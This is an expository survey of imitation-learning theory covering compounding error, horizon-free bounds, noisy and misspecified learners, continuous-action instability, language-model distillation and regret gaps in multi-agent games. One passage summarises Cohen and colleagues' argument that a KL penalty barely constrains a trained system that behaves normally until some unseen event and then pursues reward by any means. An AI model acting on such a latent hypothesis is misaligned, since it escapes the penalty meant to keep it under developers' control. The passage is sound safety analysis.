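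MIMIC-MD's bound therefore has the right exponent of H. But the new lower bound has no factor of S. With the numbers in the table it is only 0.035, less than the older bound's 0.5, so the two lower bounds together still don't show that a learner with 100 states must lose on the order of 3.5. The new bound also applies to the loss on a fixed share of datasets, not the average loss. The 2021 paper by Rajaraman and colleagues leaves open whether some policy could reduce the average to order SH/N.

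Knowing that the expert is optimal for the true reward can also shrink the gap. In the four-state example, it reduces the gap to order H/N, up to logarithmic factors, if the imitator knows the transition function. Without the transition function, knowing that the expert is optimal does not improve the worst case.

Replay estimation reaches the same order as MIMIC-MD by generating extra data. The learner clones the expert from part of the demonstrations and runs the clone to produce many new trajectories, which are reliable as long as they stay in recorded states. For trajectories through unrecorded states, it uses real demonstrations instead. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022) bounds the value gap for a deterministic expert by the smaller of SH^1.5/N and H√(S/N), up to constant and logarithmic factors. With the numbers above, the second expression is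 5 and the first is smaller, so the first applies.

A learner may have no map and no expert to ask but still be able to try things out. For this case, *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) gives lower bounds on how many demonstrations the learner needs and how many episodes it must run itself. It concludes that running episodes can help when demonstrations are few relative to the range of environments the learner has to consider.

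### Bounds that do not grow with the horizon

In 2024 Foster and colleagues proved a bound for behaviour cloning that doesn't contain H at all. For a deterministic expert, the value gap (which they call regret) is at most of order

R · ln|Π| / N,

where R is the largest total reward an episode can pay and |Π| is the number of policies in the learner's class. This looks incompatible with a lower bound of SH²/N, but the two agree.

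The new bound counts episodes that contain a mistake, rather than individual mistaken steps as the older analysis did. Suppose a candidate policy disagrees with the expert at least once in a fraction q of the expert's episodes. The chance that it matches the expert in all N demonstrations is (1−q)^N. With |Π| candidates, the chance that any policy at least this bad fits all the data is at most |Π|(1−q)^N, which drops below δ once q exceeds about ln(|Π|/δ)/N. With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 demonstrations, we can be 95% confident that a policy that fits all the data disagrees with the expert in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 episodes, regardless of episode length.

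Until the first disagreement, the learner and the expert are in the same situation, so the chance q of a disagreement during an episode is the same whichever of them is acting. A disagreement lowers the episode's return by at most R, so the value gap is at most qR.

The older analysis bounded the share of wrong steps by ln|Π|/N, then multiplied by H to bound the share of episodes with an error. That factor of H was unnecessary, because ln|Π|/N already bounds the share of episodes with an error.

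The horizon can still come back in through R and |Π|. If every step can pay up to 1, then R = H. And if the policy has a separate rule for each step, the learner has H times as many rules to learn. With S states and A actions there are A^S deterministic policies that use one rule throughout, but A^(SH) that use a new rule at each step, so ln|Π| is H times as large. With two actions and the earlier values of S, H and N, the bound without its constant comes to:

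| | One rule for all steps | A separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole episode pays at most 1 | 0.007 | 0.35 |
| Each step pays up to 1 | 0.35 | 17 |

The bottom right entry is for the setting that Rajaraman and colleagues studied, and it differs from their value of 25 only by a factor of ln 2. Most practical systems belong in the left column because they use one neural network for all steps.

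Foster and colleagues show that the linear growth in the bottom left entry is unavoidable. They construct a problem with two states, two actions and two possible experts in which every learner loses on the order of H/N, even if it can ask the expert questions, knows the transitions and can easily recover from a mistake. If the expert randomizes and each step's reward can be as high as 1, the worst-case gap rises to the order of H√(ln|Π|/N), so quadrupling the number of demonstrations only halves it.

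They prove their main results for cloning with the logarithmic loss. Counting wrong actions works equally well for a deterministic expert if the learner fits the data perfectly. If training stops a little short of the best fit, the shortfall can reduce the imitator's performance H times as much under the counting loss as under the logarithmic loss.

The paper's 2024 experiments fit the theory. Foster and colleagues trained networks to copy an expert network in Walker2d, a simulated walking figure, and in the Atari game BeamRider, with episodes of 50 to 500 steps. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's average was 1 at every length. The value gap hardly depended on episode length. In BeamRider it shrank slightly as episodes got longer, which may be because longer episodes contain more recorded actions.

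These two tasks suit the theory well, because walking for 500 steps takes no more skill than walking for 50, and the learner had the same network architecture as the expert. The gap did grow with the horizon in two other tasks. One was a car-driving game, where the effect was mild, and the other required a small language model to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute the growth to the experts needing more complex policies for longer sequences. They used the size of the expert network's weights as a rough measure of complexity, and it rose with the horizon in both tasks, much more steeply for the brackets.

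### Experts that make mistakes

Under the horizon-free bound, querying the expert brings little benefit in theory when one network is used for all steps, yet methods that query the expert often do better in practice. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on noisy experts. At each step, the demonstrator follows a good policy with probability 1−η and otherwise takes an action from some noise distribution. The learner has to do as well as the good policy, not just the noisy demonstrator.

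Behaviour cloning from demonstrations alone then needs a number of episodes that grows as (1−η)^−(H+2). Sriraman and colleagues prove that no offline method can avoid this exponential growth, even if the learner is given an exact description of the noise. For 50 steps, 10% noise multiplies the number of episodes needed by about 240, and 20% noise multiplies it by about 110,000.

The difficulty is coverage. Suppose that any wrong action takes the expert off the good path for the rest of the episode. With 10% noise, only about 1 recorded episode in 175 is still on that path at step 50. The expert's mistakes add records of some extra states, such as s1, but leave fewer records of the states that the good policy visits late in an episode.

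A learner that can ask questions can visit those late states itself and keep asking until the noise averages out. Sriraman and colleagues give an algorithm of this kind whose requirement grows only as H². For a deterministic good policy and moderate noise, the requirement need not grow with H, even if the learner doesn't know the noise distribution.

They tested the idea on language models, where the student writes an answer and the teacher indicates at each step what it would have written. One task was adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with a teacher that was either clean or corrupted 20% of the time. The other was GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the noise was extra randomness in the teacher's output. Their method did about as well as training on the teacher's recorded answers when there was little noise, and much better when there was a lot.

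## How a single imitator leaves the expert's path despite unlimited data

A learner that copies the expert exactly earns the same reward, but many learners can never do so. A small network may be unable to represent the expert's policy no matter how long it trains. A learned steering angle is always slightly off. A worn robot responds to commands differently than it did during the demonstrations. Such learners can reach off-path states however many demonstrations they have, and there they follow a default behaviour.

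### Learners that cannot represent the expert

A problem is misspecified if the learner's policy class does not contain the expert's policy. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, argue that this is common in practice. At a junction, a human driver can read hand gestures that a car's software may not recognise, and a humanoid robot cannot reproduce every movement of a human body.

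Suppose the learner in the two-route example steers so coarsely that it ends up in s1 in one of every ten episodes. More demonstrations don't improve its steering.

Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes, including an easy one, where the learner can represent the expert, and a hard one, where it can't and the expert also leaves some states unvisited. In the hard regime, no amount of data can reduce the error rate ε in the εH² bound below some positive minimum.

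In the intermediate regime, called "Goldilocks", the learner still can't represent the expert, but the expert occasionally visits every state the learner might reach. A learner with a simulator can find out which states its own mistakes lead to and give the expert's records from those states more weight. If the learner enters s1 in 10% of episodes and the expert does so in 0.1%, each record from s1 should count 100 times.

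Demonstrations also don't show which mistakes lose a lot of reward. In a 100-step task with a reward of 1 per step, suppose a learner can represent only two policies. One errs on 1% of steps, but its first error ends all further reward. The other errs on 5% of steps, and each error loses only that step's reward. Behaviour cloning selects the first policy because it matches more of the expert's actions, and unlimited data only makes that choice more certain. On average, the first policy loses about 37 and the second loses 5. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues conclude that a misspecified learner has to interact with the environment to find out which of its unavoidable mistakes matter.

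If the learner knows the transition function, it can compute the occupancy measure of each policy in its class and look for the one closest to the expert's. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give an algorithm of this kind, called STILE. In a discounted problem, its value gap is at most

3/(1−γ) · min ‖d^π − d^E‖₁ + a term that shrinks as the data grow.

Here ‖d^π − d^E‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two occupancy measures, and the minimum is over the learner's policies. If the closest policy differs from the expert by 0.02 and γ = 0.99, the first term is 6 even with unlimited data, while the highest possible return is 100.

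STILE compares every pair of policies, which is impossible for neural networks. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a lower bound that rules out a general shortcut. For problems with up to 2^H policies, any method needs a number of queries proportional to the number of policies, even if it has access to the value of the expert's actions.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues' practical algorithm, GUITAR, therefore needs a further assumption. GUITAR alternates between learning a reward function that separates the expert's behaviour from the learner's and improving the policy under that reward. The assumption concerns the difference, at the expert's states, between the gain from the best possible action in each state and the gain that the best policy in the class can achieve, taking the largest such difference over all current policies and reward functions. With unlimited demonstrations and enough practice,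 the value gap is at most H times this difference. The difference can be as large as H, so the bound rules out quadratic growth only if the difference stays small as tasks get longer. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues note that their condition doesn't account for whether any policy can recover from a mistake, which matters in cliff-like problems.

GUITAR trains the learner from chosen states rather than always from the start. These can include the expert's states, but a misspecified learner may be unable to reach them. A robot that practises dunking from just below the basketball rim gains nothing if it cannot jump that high. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore add states visited by a policy that the learner can execute, even if that policy is worse than the expert's.

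The test used a maze where a barrier blocked the simulated robot from the expert's route. GUITAR was the only interactive method that solved the maze. But the added states came from the best policy available to the learner, which a developer would not normally have before training.

### Copying values instead of actions

A learner that can't represent the expert's policy may still be able to represent the value of the expert's actions. The expert's value function Q(s, a) gives the average reward from taking action a in state s and following the expert from then on. Viano, Moulin and colleagues show in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) that this function can be far simpler than the policy.

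In one example, the expert sees a string of n bits and uses a complicated rule to choose between two equally good actions. A policy class that covers all the possible rules has at least 2^(2^n − n − 1) members, so specifying one takes over a million bits when n = 20. Because the two actions are equally good, the value function is the same under every rule, and a family with two parameters contains it.

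Demonstrations alone are not enough to exploit this simplicity. Viano and colleagues prove this with a version of the two-route example in which the expert's road has no penalties, but one of the turns in s1 has a penalty of 1. The right turn is penalised in one environment and the left turn in the other. The expert knows which turn is penalised and would take the other, so it is expert L in the first environment and expert R in the second. It always drives to s2, so its demonstrations are the same in both.

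Both roads out of s0 have a value of zero, since an expert in s1 would take the correct turn and lose nothing. A learner whose action probabilities depend only on the values it assigns to the actions must therefore give the two roads equal probability, so it enters s1 half the time. There it has no information about which turn is correct. Averaged over the two environments, it takes the wrong turn half the time, so its expected loss is 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4. In at least one environment, its expected loss is therefore 1/4 or more, even with infinitely many demonstrations.

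Many methods choose actions this way, including the widely used IQ-Learn and SPOIL, an offline algorithm from 2025. Viano and colleagues ran SPOIL 500 times, each time on one of these two environments chosen at random, and its average loss stayed at the predicted constant.

After one demonstration, behaviour cloning repeats the expert's choice of road and never reaches s1. The value-based learner fails because it doesn't use the demonstrations to learn which of two equally good roads the expert takes.

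Viano and colleagues use many copies of the example to cover every offline method, including those that memorise the expert's choices. One copy is a common starting point, and X others are rare ones, each with probability 8ε/X. In each rare copy, a coin toss decides which road leads to the state with the penalised turn. One more toss, shared by all copies, decides which turn has no penalty. This gives 2^(X+1) possible environments but only two possible value functions.

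If a rare copy is missing from the demonstrations, the learner takes the risky road with probability 1/2 and then the bad turn with probability 1/2, so it loses 1/4 there. The total loss is about 2ε times the chance that a given rare copy is missing. To reduce the loss to ε, the learner must see at least half of the rare copies. With X = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, this takes about 8,700 demonstrations, and the number doubles if X doubles. The number of demonstrations needed therefore depends on the number of possible expert policies, even though the learner started with only two candidate value functions. This loss is sampling error, unlike the 1/4 loss of learners that rely on values alone.

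By asking one question in a state with the penalised turn, the learner would find out which turn carries no penalty in every state. It could then take either road from every start without a penalty.

#### An interactive method

Viano and colleagues' algorithm, OVI, asks such questions. It rests on an identity called the performance difference lemma:

value gap = Σ_h E[ Q_h(s, expert's action) − Q_h(s, learner's action) ].

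The sum runs over the steps, and each term is an average over the states the learner visits at that step. Demonstrations cover the states the expert visits, so an offline learner may have no data for some terms.

OVI trains its policy one step at a time. For step h, it runs the policy already learned for the earlier steps, records the states it reaches and asks the expert for an action in each. It then chooses the candidate value function that gives the expert's actions the largest advantage over the current policy, and raises the probability of actions to which this function assigns high values. After repeating this choice and update many times, it averages the resulting policies and goes on to step h + 1.

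To get within ε of the expert's return, OVI needs a number of expert answers of order

H⁵ · R⁴ · log A · log|Q| / ε⁴,

where R is the largest total reward, A the number of actions and |Q| the number of candidate value functions. The size of the policy class doesn't appear. But the guarantee is loose: for 50 steps, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, the factor H⁵/ε⁴ alone is about 3 trillion. A variant reduces the number of answers to order H³R² log|Q|/ε², for which the corresponding factor is 12.5 million, though it still has to run its own policy about as often as before.

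Knowing the reward function does not replace knowing the value function, because the reward shows which states are good but not which actions lead to them. Viano and colleagues construct two-step problems in which the learner knows the reward exactly and can query the expert, yet still needs on the order of X/ε episodes.

OVI can match the expert's return without following the expert's path. In a larger version of the two-route problem, its value gap fell much faster than that of DAgger, an older method that queries the expert and copies its answers. DAgger's trajectories became more like the expert's during training, while OVI's stayed as different as before.

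The main experiment used four standard control tasks: balancing a pole, swinging up a two-link arm, landing a spacecraft and swinging up a pendulum. The expert was a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each. The learners also had two hidden layers, with widths ranging from 64 neurons down to 2. Each offline method received 10 expert trajectories, and each interactive method received expert answers on 10 of its own trajectories. Viano and colleagues repeated every run with 50 random seeds.

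With full-width networks, behaviour cloning and DAgger performed well on all four tasks. Both got worse as the networks shrank, while OVI still performed well with 2 neurons per layer. SPOIL also tended to deteriorate faster than OVI. The reason for OVI's advantage seems to vary by task. Methods that learn values did best on the pole and the two-link arm, while methods that query the expert did best on the other two tasks, whether or not they learn values. The experiments used a simplified OVI with one policy for all steps, so they support the general idea more than the exact guarantee.

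#### An expert that visits more states

An offline learner can also succeed if the expert explores. Viano and colleagues compare how often each policy the learner might produce visits a state at a given step with how often the expert does, and call the largest ratio C. SPOIL can match the expert from demonstrations alone if C is finite, the expert is optimal, and the candidate value functions include the expert's. The number of demonstrations it needs grows at most as C⁴, or as C² if the set of candidate value functions is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members.

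In the two-route problem, the learner enters s1 half the time and the expert never does, so C is infinite. If the expert entered s1 once in 100 episodes, C would be 50, and the bound would contain a factor of 6.25 million, or 2,500 in the convex case. This expert would still be optimal, because both routes are equally good. Viano and colleagues do not think the condition is easy to meet in practice.

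### Actions that are never exactly right

When actions are continuous, as steering angles and motor torques are, a learner can only come close to the expert's choice. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, illustrate this with an expert whose action depends on a single number between 0 and 1 and never changes faster than that number does. From n examples, a learner can get within about 1/n of the expert's action, but it has zero probability of matching it exactly. The horizon-free bound of Foster and colleagues doesn't help in this case because it counts every episode with any disagreement, which means all of them.

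A small error in the steering angle may still be harmless if the environment is stable, so that disturbances die out. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong form of stability, in which the effect of a disturbance shrinks exponentially, for example by 10% at each step. They require it both when the expert is in control and when the system runs on inputs that don't depend on its state.

Even then, errors can grow exponentially. Let ε_n be the typical error in the learner's actions on the expert's own states after n demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of problems in which some learner achieves ε_n = n^(−s/k), where s and k are whole numbers that set the difficulty of the underlying curve-fitting task. But in at least one of the problems, the cost of running the learned policy is at least of order

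min( 1.05^H · ε_n , 1/(ML²) ),

where L and M limit how steeply the policy can change with the state and how sharply it can bend.

The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. If ε_n falls as 1/√n, offsetting a factor of 130 takes about 17,000 times as many demonstrations. For a task of fixed length, the bound goes to zero as the data grow, so this is a weaker obstacle than an unidentifiable action. But the required number of demonstrations grows exponentially with task length.

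#### Why stability does not prevent the growth

A simplified one-dimensional example shows how a stable system can become unstable under a sensible policy. Suppose the state x is a car's distance from the centre of a lane, and u is the steering action. The next state is 0.5x + u in one car and 0.5x − u in another, where the steering works the opposite way. With no steering, both cars drift back to the centre.

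The expert in the first car plays u = −0.6x, which gives a next state of −0.1x. The expert in the second plays u = 0.6x, which also gives −0.1x. If the learner uses the first expert's rule in the second car, the next state is 1.1x, so an initial error of one millimetre grows to about 12 centimetres after 50 steps and nearly 14 metres after 100. Demonstrations that stay exactly at the centre contain only x = 0 and u = 0, so they don't show which car the learner has.

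In this simplification, the learner could stay safe by never steering. Simchowitz and colleagues rule this out with a construction based on a pair of two-dimensional systems, where a policy can avoid destabilising either system only by copying the expert poorly on the demonstrated states.

Longer demonstrations do not help. The theorem already assumes demonstrations as long as the learner's own run, and the bound grows with that length. In the hard construction, the expert's position along one direction stays at exactly zero, so a demonstration of 1,000 steps contains no more corrections in that direction than one of ten steps.

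The theorem assumes that the learner doesn't know the dynamics, since otherwise it could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable. It also assumes that the learner can't experiment in the environment or question the expert. The learner's policy must be "simple", meaning that it depends only on the current state, its average action varies smoothly with the state, and any random noise it adds has the same distribution in every state. The theorem doesn't depend on how the learner finds the policy, so it also covers offline reinforcement learning with known rewards.

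Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the dynamics themselves can be unstable, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth, whatever policies it uses.

#### Chunked actions and noisy demonstrations

In stable systems, a more complex policy can avoid the lower bound. For example, a policy can use action chunking, where it chooses several actions at once and carries them out without observing the state in between. While a chunk runs, the policy cannot react wrongly to its own error, and the error has time to shrink because the system is stable.

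Simchowitz and colleagues tested this on their hard example. Ordinary behaviour cloning had large compounding errors. Diffusion Policy, a method that generates actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better, and chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. But applying no control did better in the end than every learned policy, because the system returns to rest by itself. The experiment shows that chunking limits the growth of errors, but not that the resulting policy is good.

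Another option is to change the data. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behaviour cloning has limited compounding error if the expert's trajectories are sufficiently spread out and the expert is smooth and keeps the system stable. This holds even if the system would be unstable without the expert. DART, an older method, spreads the data by disturbing the expert during the demonstrations, so the records include the expert's corrections. In the car example, a small push to one side would show which way the expert steers back.

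A learner that can practise in the environment can also collect recovery data itself. *Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents RECON, a method for learners that train partly inside a learned model of the environment. Such learners often avoid states where the model is uncertain, so they collect little data just off the expert's path and the model stays inaccurate there.

RECON adds a second policy, the explorer, which looks for states where the model's predictions are uncertain and from which the main policy can return to expert-like behaviour, according to a simulation in the model. In a 500-step episode, the explorer acts for 150 steps, in 15 bursts of ten, and the main policy acts for the rest. Only the main policy is used after training.

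Chen and colleagues compared RECON with CMIL, which trains the same kind of main policy without the explorer. These are some of the results, averaged over three random seeds:

| Task and condition | CMIL | RECON |
|---|---|---|
| Point maze, undisturbed | 41.3% success | 100% success |
| Point maze, delayed actions | 30.3% | 100% |
| Closing a tap, delayed actions | 5% | 85% |
| Hopping robot, delayed actions | return of 408.5 | return of 596.2 |
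| Opening a drawer, impulse or scale test | 100% | 92.6% |
| Hammering, impulse or scale test | 10% | 3.9% |

RECON made large gains on several tasks but did worse on others, and with only three seeds, chance could have strongly affected these results. When Chen and colleagues removed the recoverability condition and let the explorer seek any uncertain state, later performance fell, most clearly in the point maze and a walking task.

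RECON learns how the environment behaves off the expert's path and assumes that the right thing to do there is to return to expert-like behaviour. It does not learn what the expert would do there. That assumption is reasonable for a robot that has been knocked off balance, but it would be wrong where the expert would respond to a deviation by stopping or changing its goal.

### Language models

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. The transition function is known, since it adds the chosen token to the end of the state.

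Developers often train a small student model on texts written by a larger teacher, which is called distillation. The student learns how the teacher continues its own text, but when the student writes by itself, it has to continue what it has written. If it makes an error in 1% of steps, about 40% of its 50-step calculations contain at least one error. The teacher's texts may include few or no examples of how to continue after an error such as "7 × 8 = 54".

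The way the teacher generates text determines whether such a prefix is formally off-path. Language models usually give every token some positive probability, so a teacher that samples from all of them would eventually write any prefix. Many systems exclude unlikely tokens, which makes some prefixes impossible. In either case, a student much smaller than its teacher is probably misspecified, so it will keep making mistakes no matter how many texts it trains on.

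On-policy distillation addresses this by letting the student write and having the teacher judge each token. In Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), a student with 8 billion parameters scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, after training on teacher-written texts. Further training by on-policy distillation raised this to 74.4% and took 1,800 hours of processor time. Reinforcement learning from the same starting point reached 67.6% and took 17,920 hours. The report doesn't compare on-policy distillation with an equal amount of extra training on teacher-written texts, so part of the gain may come from the additional training. In their 2026 experiments, Sriraman and colleagues compared the two kinds of distillation and found that the on-policy kind had a large advantage only when the teacher was noisy.

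OVI gives a possible theoretical reason to combine on-policy distillation with a model that scores intermediate steps. A method that scores only complete answers may have to search through all of them, and with 50,000 possible tokens there are about 10^470 answers of 100 tokens. A learner that can represent the value of each next token can make 100 separate choices instead. Viano and colleagues did not test this on language models and leave open whether it would help in practice.

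#### A penalty for leaving the imitator's path

Developers also train imitative language models further with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to increase its reward. To prevent odd behaviour, they often subtract a penalty from the reward for differing from the original imitator. The penalty is usually the average of ln(p/q) over text the new model generates, where p and q are the probabilities that the new model and the imitator give to that text.

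In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell argue that this penalty does little to constrain behaviour in unprecedented situations. In the two-route example, suppose the true expert is R, which would never turn left in s1. A penalty measured against R would be infinite for a left turn. But an imitator that assigns L and R equal probability gives a left turn a probability of 50%. Measured against that imitator, the penalty for a policy that always turns left in s1 is only ln 2, or about 0.7, however harmful the turn is.

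The same reasoning applies to long sequences of actions. An imitator that considers many hypotheses may include one in which the demonstrator behaves normally until some event that has never happened, and afterwards pursues reward by any means. No demonstration is evidence against this hypothesis. If the imitator gives it a probability of one in a million when the event occurs, a policy that acts on it incurs a KL penalty of at most ln 1,000,000, or about 14, over the rest of the episode, however long that is. Causing the event adds to the penalty, but the event might be as simple as a single unusual word.

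The argument assumes that the imitator spreads its beliefs over hypotheses in roughly this Bayesian way, that the reward differs from what the developers want, and that the trained system is capable enough to find and exploit the difference. Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned a language model and reported evidence that the problem plausibly matters in practice, though they considered 2024 systems too weak to show exactly the predicted failure.

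The Bayesian assumption seems the most open to doubt. A neural network might continue familiar behaviour after an unfamiliar prefix and give harmful continuations a very low probability. The penalty would then work well, but this would depend on how networks generalise, and the demonstrations would not guarantee it.

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The system would avoid any action that the demonstrator might not take under some still-plausible hypothesis. In s1 this rules out both turns, so the system would have to ask for help.

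### A different body after training

A learner can also copy the expert perfectly and still fail because the environment changes. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues tested this with simulated robots whose limb lengths and joint ranges differed from those of the robot in the demonstrations. The same motor commands led to different states, and behaviour cloning performed poorly. More demonstrations with the original body would not have shown how to control the new one. The new body could not take the expert's poses, so the GUITAR algorithm could not start from the expert's states. It learned faster than a standard inverse reinforcement learning method when it started from states that a good policy reached with the new body.

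## Value gap and regret gap: why an exact copy can still be exploited

The learners discussed so far left the expert's path because they made errors or because their bodies had changed. When several agents share an environment, another agent can take even a perfect copy of the expert off that path. As long as every agent follows the copied policy, each earns what it would have earned under the expert's, but the copy may give one of them a strong reason to deviate.

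### Two ways to score a copied policy

Let J_i(π) be agent i's average return when all agents follow the expert's policy π, and J_i(π̂) the same for the learner's policy π̂. With several agents, the value gap is the largest loss that any of them suffers from the change of policy:

value gap = max over i of [J_i(π) − J_i(π̂)].

Regret takes disobedience into account. A deviation φ is a rule that turns the current state and the recommended action into the action an agent actually plays. Let J_i(π, φ) be agent i's return when it applies φ and everyone else obeys π. Then

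regret(π) = max over i and φ of [J_i(π, φ) − J_i(π)],

regret gap = regret(π̂) − regret(π).

Regret is never negative, because the possible deviations include obeying the recommendations, which changes nothing. If the agents may use any deviation, a policy with zero regret is a correlated equilibrium.

The two drivers who must cross a river by bridge or tunnel show how the measures differ.

| What the app recommends | Average crossing if both obey | Best average for one driver who may deviate | Regret |
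|---|---|---|---|
| One driver to the bridge, the other to the tunnel | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 0 |
| A separate coin toss for each driver | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 0 |
| Both drivers to the bridge | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |

If the expert sends the drivers different ways, a learner that chooses each driver's route by coin toss has a value gap of 5 minutes and a regret gap of zero. If the learner sends both drivers to the bridge, both gaps are 10 minutes.

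Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) introduced the idea of comparing a learner's regret with the expert's in *Computational Rationalization*. They studied one-shot games, in which all players act once and at the same time. Their learner sees the players' choices but not their preferences. Their extended version of the paper (2013) gives the example of drivers who share a road network. An observer can measure the time and distance of each route, but not how much a driver cares about either.

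Waugh and colleagues assume that a player's utility is a weighted sum of such features, with unknown weights. They therefore require the learner's policy to have no more regret than the observed behaviour under every possible set of weights, a condition they call strong rationality. If a learner fails this test for weights that turn out to be the true ones, the players would prefer their original behaviour.

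A one-shot game has no off-path states, because the players are always in its only state. With enough demonstrations, a learner can copy the probability of every combination of actions and so match the expert's regret exactly. This may no longer hold when the game continues after a deviation, as it does in Markov games. Tang and colleagues extended the regret gap to these games, and they mention that a 2021 paper had briefly considered the measure there without exploring its properties. Viano and colleagues credit Tang and colleagues with the first explicit use of the Nash gap as the goal of imitation with any number of players.

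For a single agent, the value gap and the regret gap are equal. An agent acting alone can deviate by ignoring the recommendations and playing the best possible policy, which earns J*. The learner's regret is then J* − J(π̂) and the expert's is J* − J(π). J* cancels from the difference, leaving the value gap, J(π) − J(π̂). With several agents there is no common J* to cancel, because the most an agent can earn by deviating depends on how the others respond, which may differ between π̂ and π.

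### Where the off-path recommendations enter

Tang and colleagues make this precise by splitting an agent's gain from disobeying the learner into three differences. They add and subtract the agent's return under the expert, both with and without the deviation:

J_i(π̂, φ) − J_i(π̂) = [J_i(π̂, φ) − J_i(π, φ)] + [J_i(π, φ) − J_i(π)] + [J_i(π) − J_i(π̂)].

| Difference | What it measures | Size for an exact copy |
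|---|---|---|
| J_i(π̂, φ) − J_i(π, φ) | How much more agent i earns with φ under the learner than under the expert | Depends on off-path recommendations |
| J_i(π, φ) − J_i(π) | What agent i would gain by disobeying the expert | At most the expert's regret |
| J_i(π) − J_i(π̂) | What agent i loses by the change of policy if everyone obeys | Zero |

The difference in the top row can be called the response term, since it reflects how the other agents' instructions change after a deviation. For an exact copy, the regret gap can't exceed the largest response term.

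The learner gives a deviating agent and the other agents the same recommendations as the expert until the game first enters an off-path state, so up to that point episodes have the same probabilities under both policies. If a deviation leads off the path with probability p, and the two policies' returns from then on differ by at most D, the response term is at most pD. For example, if an agent can reach s1 in half of its episodes and the returns from there differ by at most 10, the response term is at most 5.

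Demonstrations don't help to estimate this term, because they contain no off-path recommendations.

### A perfect copy with almost the largest possible regret

Tang and colleagues prove that the response term can grow in proportion to episode length. The proof uses their two-agent version of the two-route example, in which each agent has three actions and both always receive the same reward.

In s0 the expert recommends action 1 to both agents, which leads them through s2 along a path with no reward. If the first agent plays 2 while the second plays 1, they go to s1 instead. If they play the same two actions again in s1, they enter a path where every state gives a reward of 1 until the episode ends. If both play 3 in s1, they move to the path with no reward, and neither agent can prevent this by changing only its own action.

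The expert would recommend action 3 to both agents in s1. Neither agent could then reach the rewarded path by deviating alone, so the expert's regret is zero. The learner matches the expert except in s1, where it recommends action 1 to both agents. When both agents follow their recommendations, they never reach s1, so the two policies have identical state-action occupancy measures and the same value under every reward function.

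But the first agent can now gain by disobeying. It plays 2 in s0 and again in s1, while the second agent obeys and plays 1 both times. They reach the rewarded path at the third step and collect a reward of 1 in each of the remaining H − 2 steps. When H = 11, the regret gap is 9. All of it comes from the response term, because the deviation earns 9 under the learner and nothing under the expert.

Bergerault and colleagues adapt this proof to the Nash gap in discounted games, where it gives a gap of order 1/(1−γ). This is the largest possible gap up to a constant factor, since total discounted rewards are also of order 1/(1−γ).

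The first agent's deviation harms no one in this game, because both agents receive the same reward and so gain equally from it. The theorem shows that the copied policy is unstable, but this instability can make one agent lose only in a game where the agents' interests are opposed.

### What equal regret implies about value

An exact match in value thus guarantees nothing about regret. Equal regret doesn't guarantee equal value either, since the coin-tossing app has the same regret as the expert but its crossings take 5 minutes longer. Tang and colleagues make the same point with a one-shot game that has two equilibria with different payoffs.

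The coin-tossing app matches the expert's regret only under the drivers' actual reward, which is the time they save. Matching it under every reward function is much harder. Tang and colleagues prove that a learner that does so also matches the expert's value. This holds if the reward functions include every assignment of numbers between −1 and 1 to states and joint actions, and if agents may use every deviation.

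The proof considers one state and one joint action at a time. Suppose every agent receives −1 whenever the agents play joint action a in state s, and 0 otherwise. If all agents obey, each one's return is −H · ρ(s, a), where ρ is the state-action occupancy measure. An agent can earn 0 by never playing its own part of a in s, so the policy's regret is H · ρ(s, a). If the learner and the expert have the same regret under this reward, they therefore have the same ρ(s, a). Repeating the argument for every state and joint action shows that they have the same occupancy measure and therefore the same value.

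The proof still works if the learner is only required to have no more regret than the expert. The learner's occupancy measure then can't be larger than the expert's anywhere, and because both sum to 1, it can't be smaller anywhere either. So a condition like strong rationality fully determines behaviour on the expert's path if the set of possible rewards is rich enough. With only a few features, the condition doesn't fully determine that behaviour, and in their extended paper Waugh and colleagues add a separate constraint to preserve each player's utility.

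A small regret gap also ensures that if the expert is in an approximate equilibrium, the learner is too. By the definition of the regret gap, if no agent can gain more than δ₁ by disobeying the expert, and the regret gap is at most δ₂, then no agent can gain more than δ₁ + δ₂ by disobeying the learner. Waugh and colleagues had used the same reasoning for one-shot games. A small value gap gives no such guarantee. In the game with the paid road, the expert is in an exact correlated equilibrium and the value gap is zero, yet one agent can gain H − 2 by disobeying the learner.

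Developers who want drivers to keep following an app should therefore aim for a small regret gap. However, a small gap only limits how much more drivers can gain by ignoring the new version than by ignoring the expert, which here is the old version. If drivers could save 10 minutes by ignoring the old version, they may still be able to do so with a new version whose regret gap is zero.

### From one bad copy to every learner

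The theorem about the rewarded path proves that a bad copy exists, but not that every learner must produce one. The demonstrations are equally consistent with recommending action 3 in s1, and a copy that does so has no regret. If the learner instead chose uniformly among the three actions, the first agent could still gain at least (H−2)/3 by always playing action 2, which is a gain of at least 3 in an 11-step episode.

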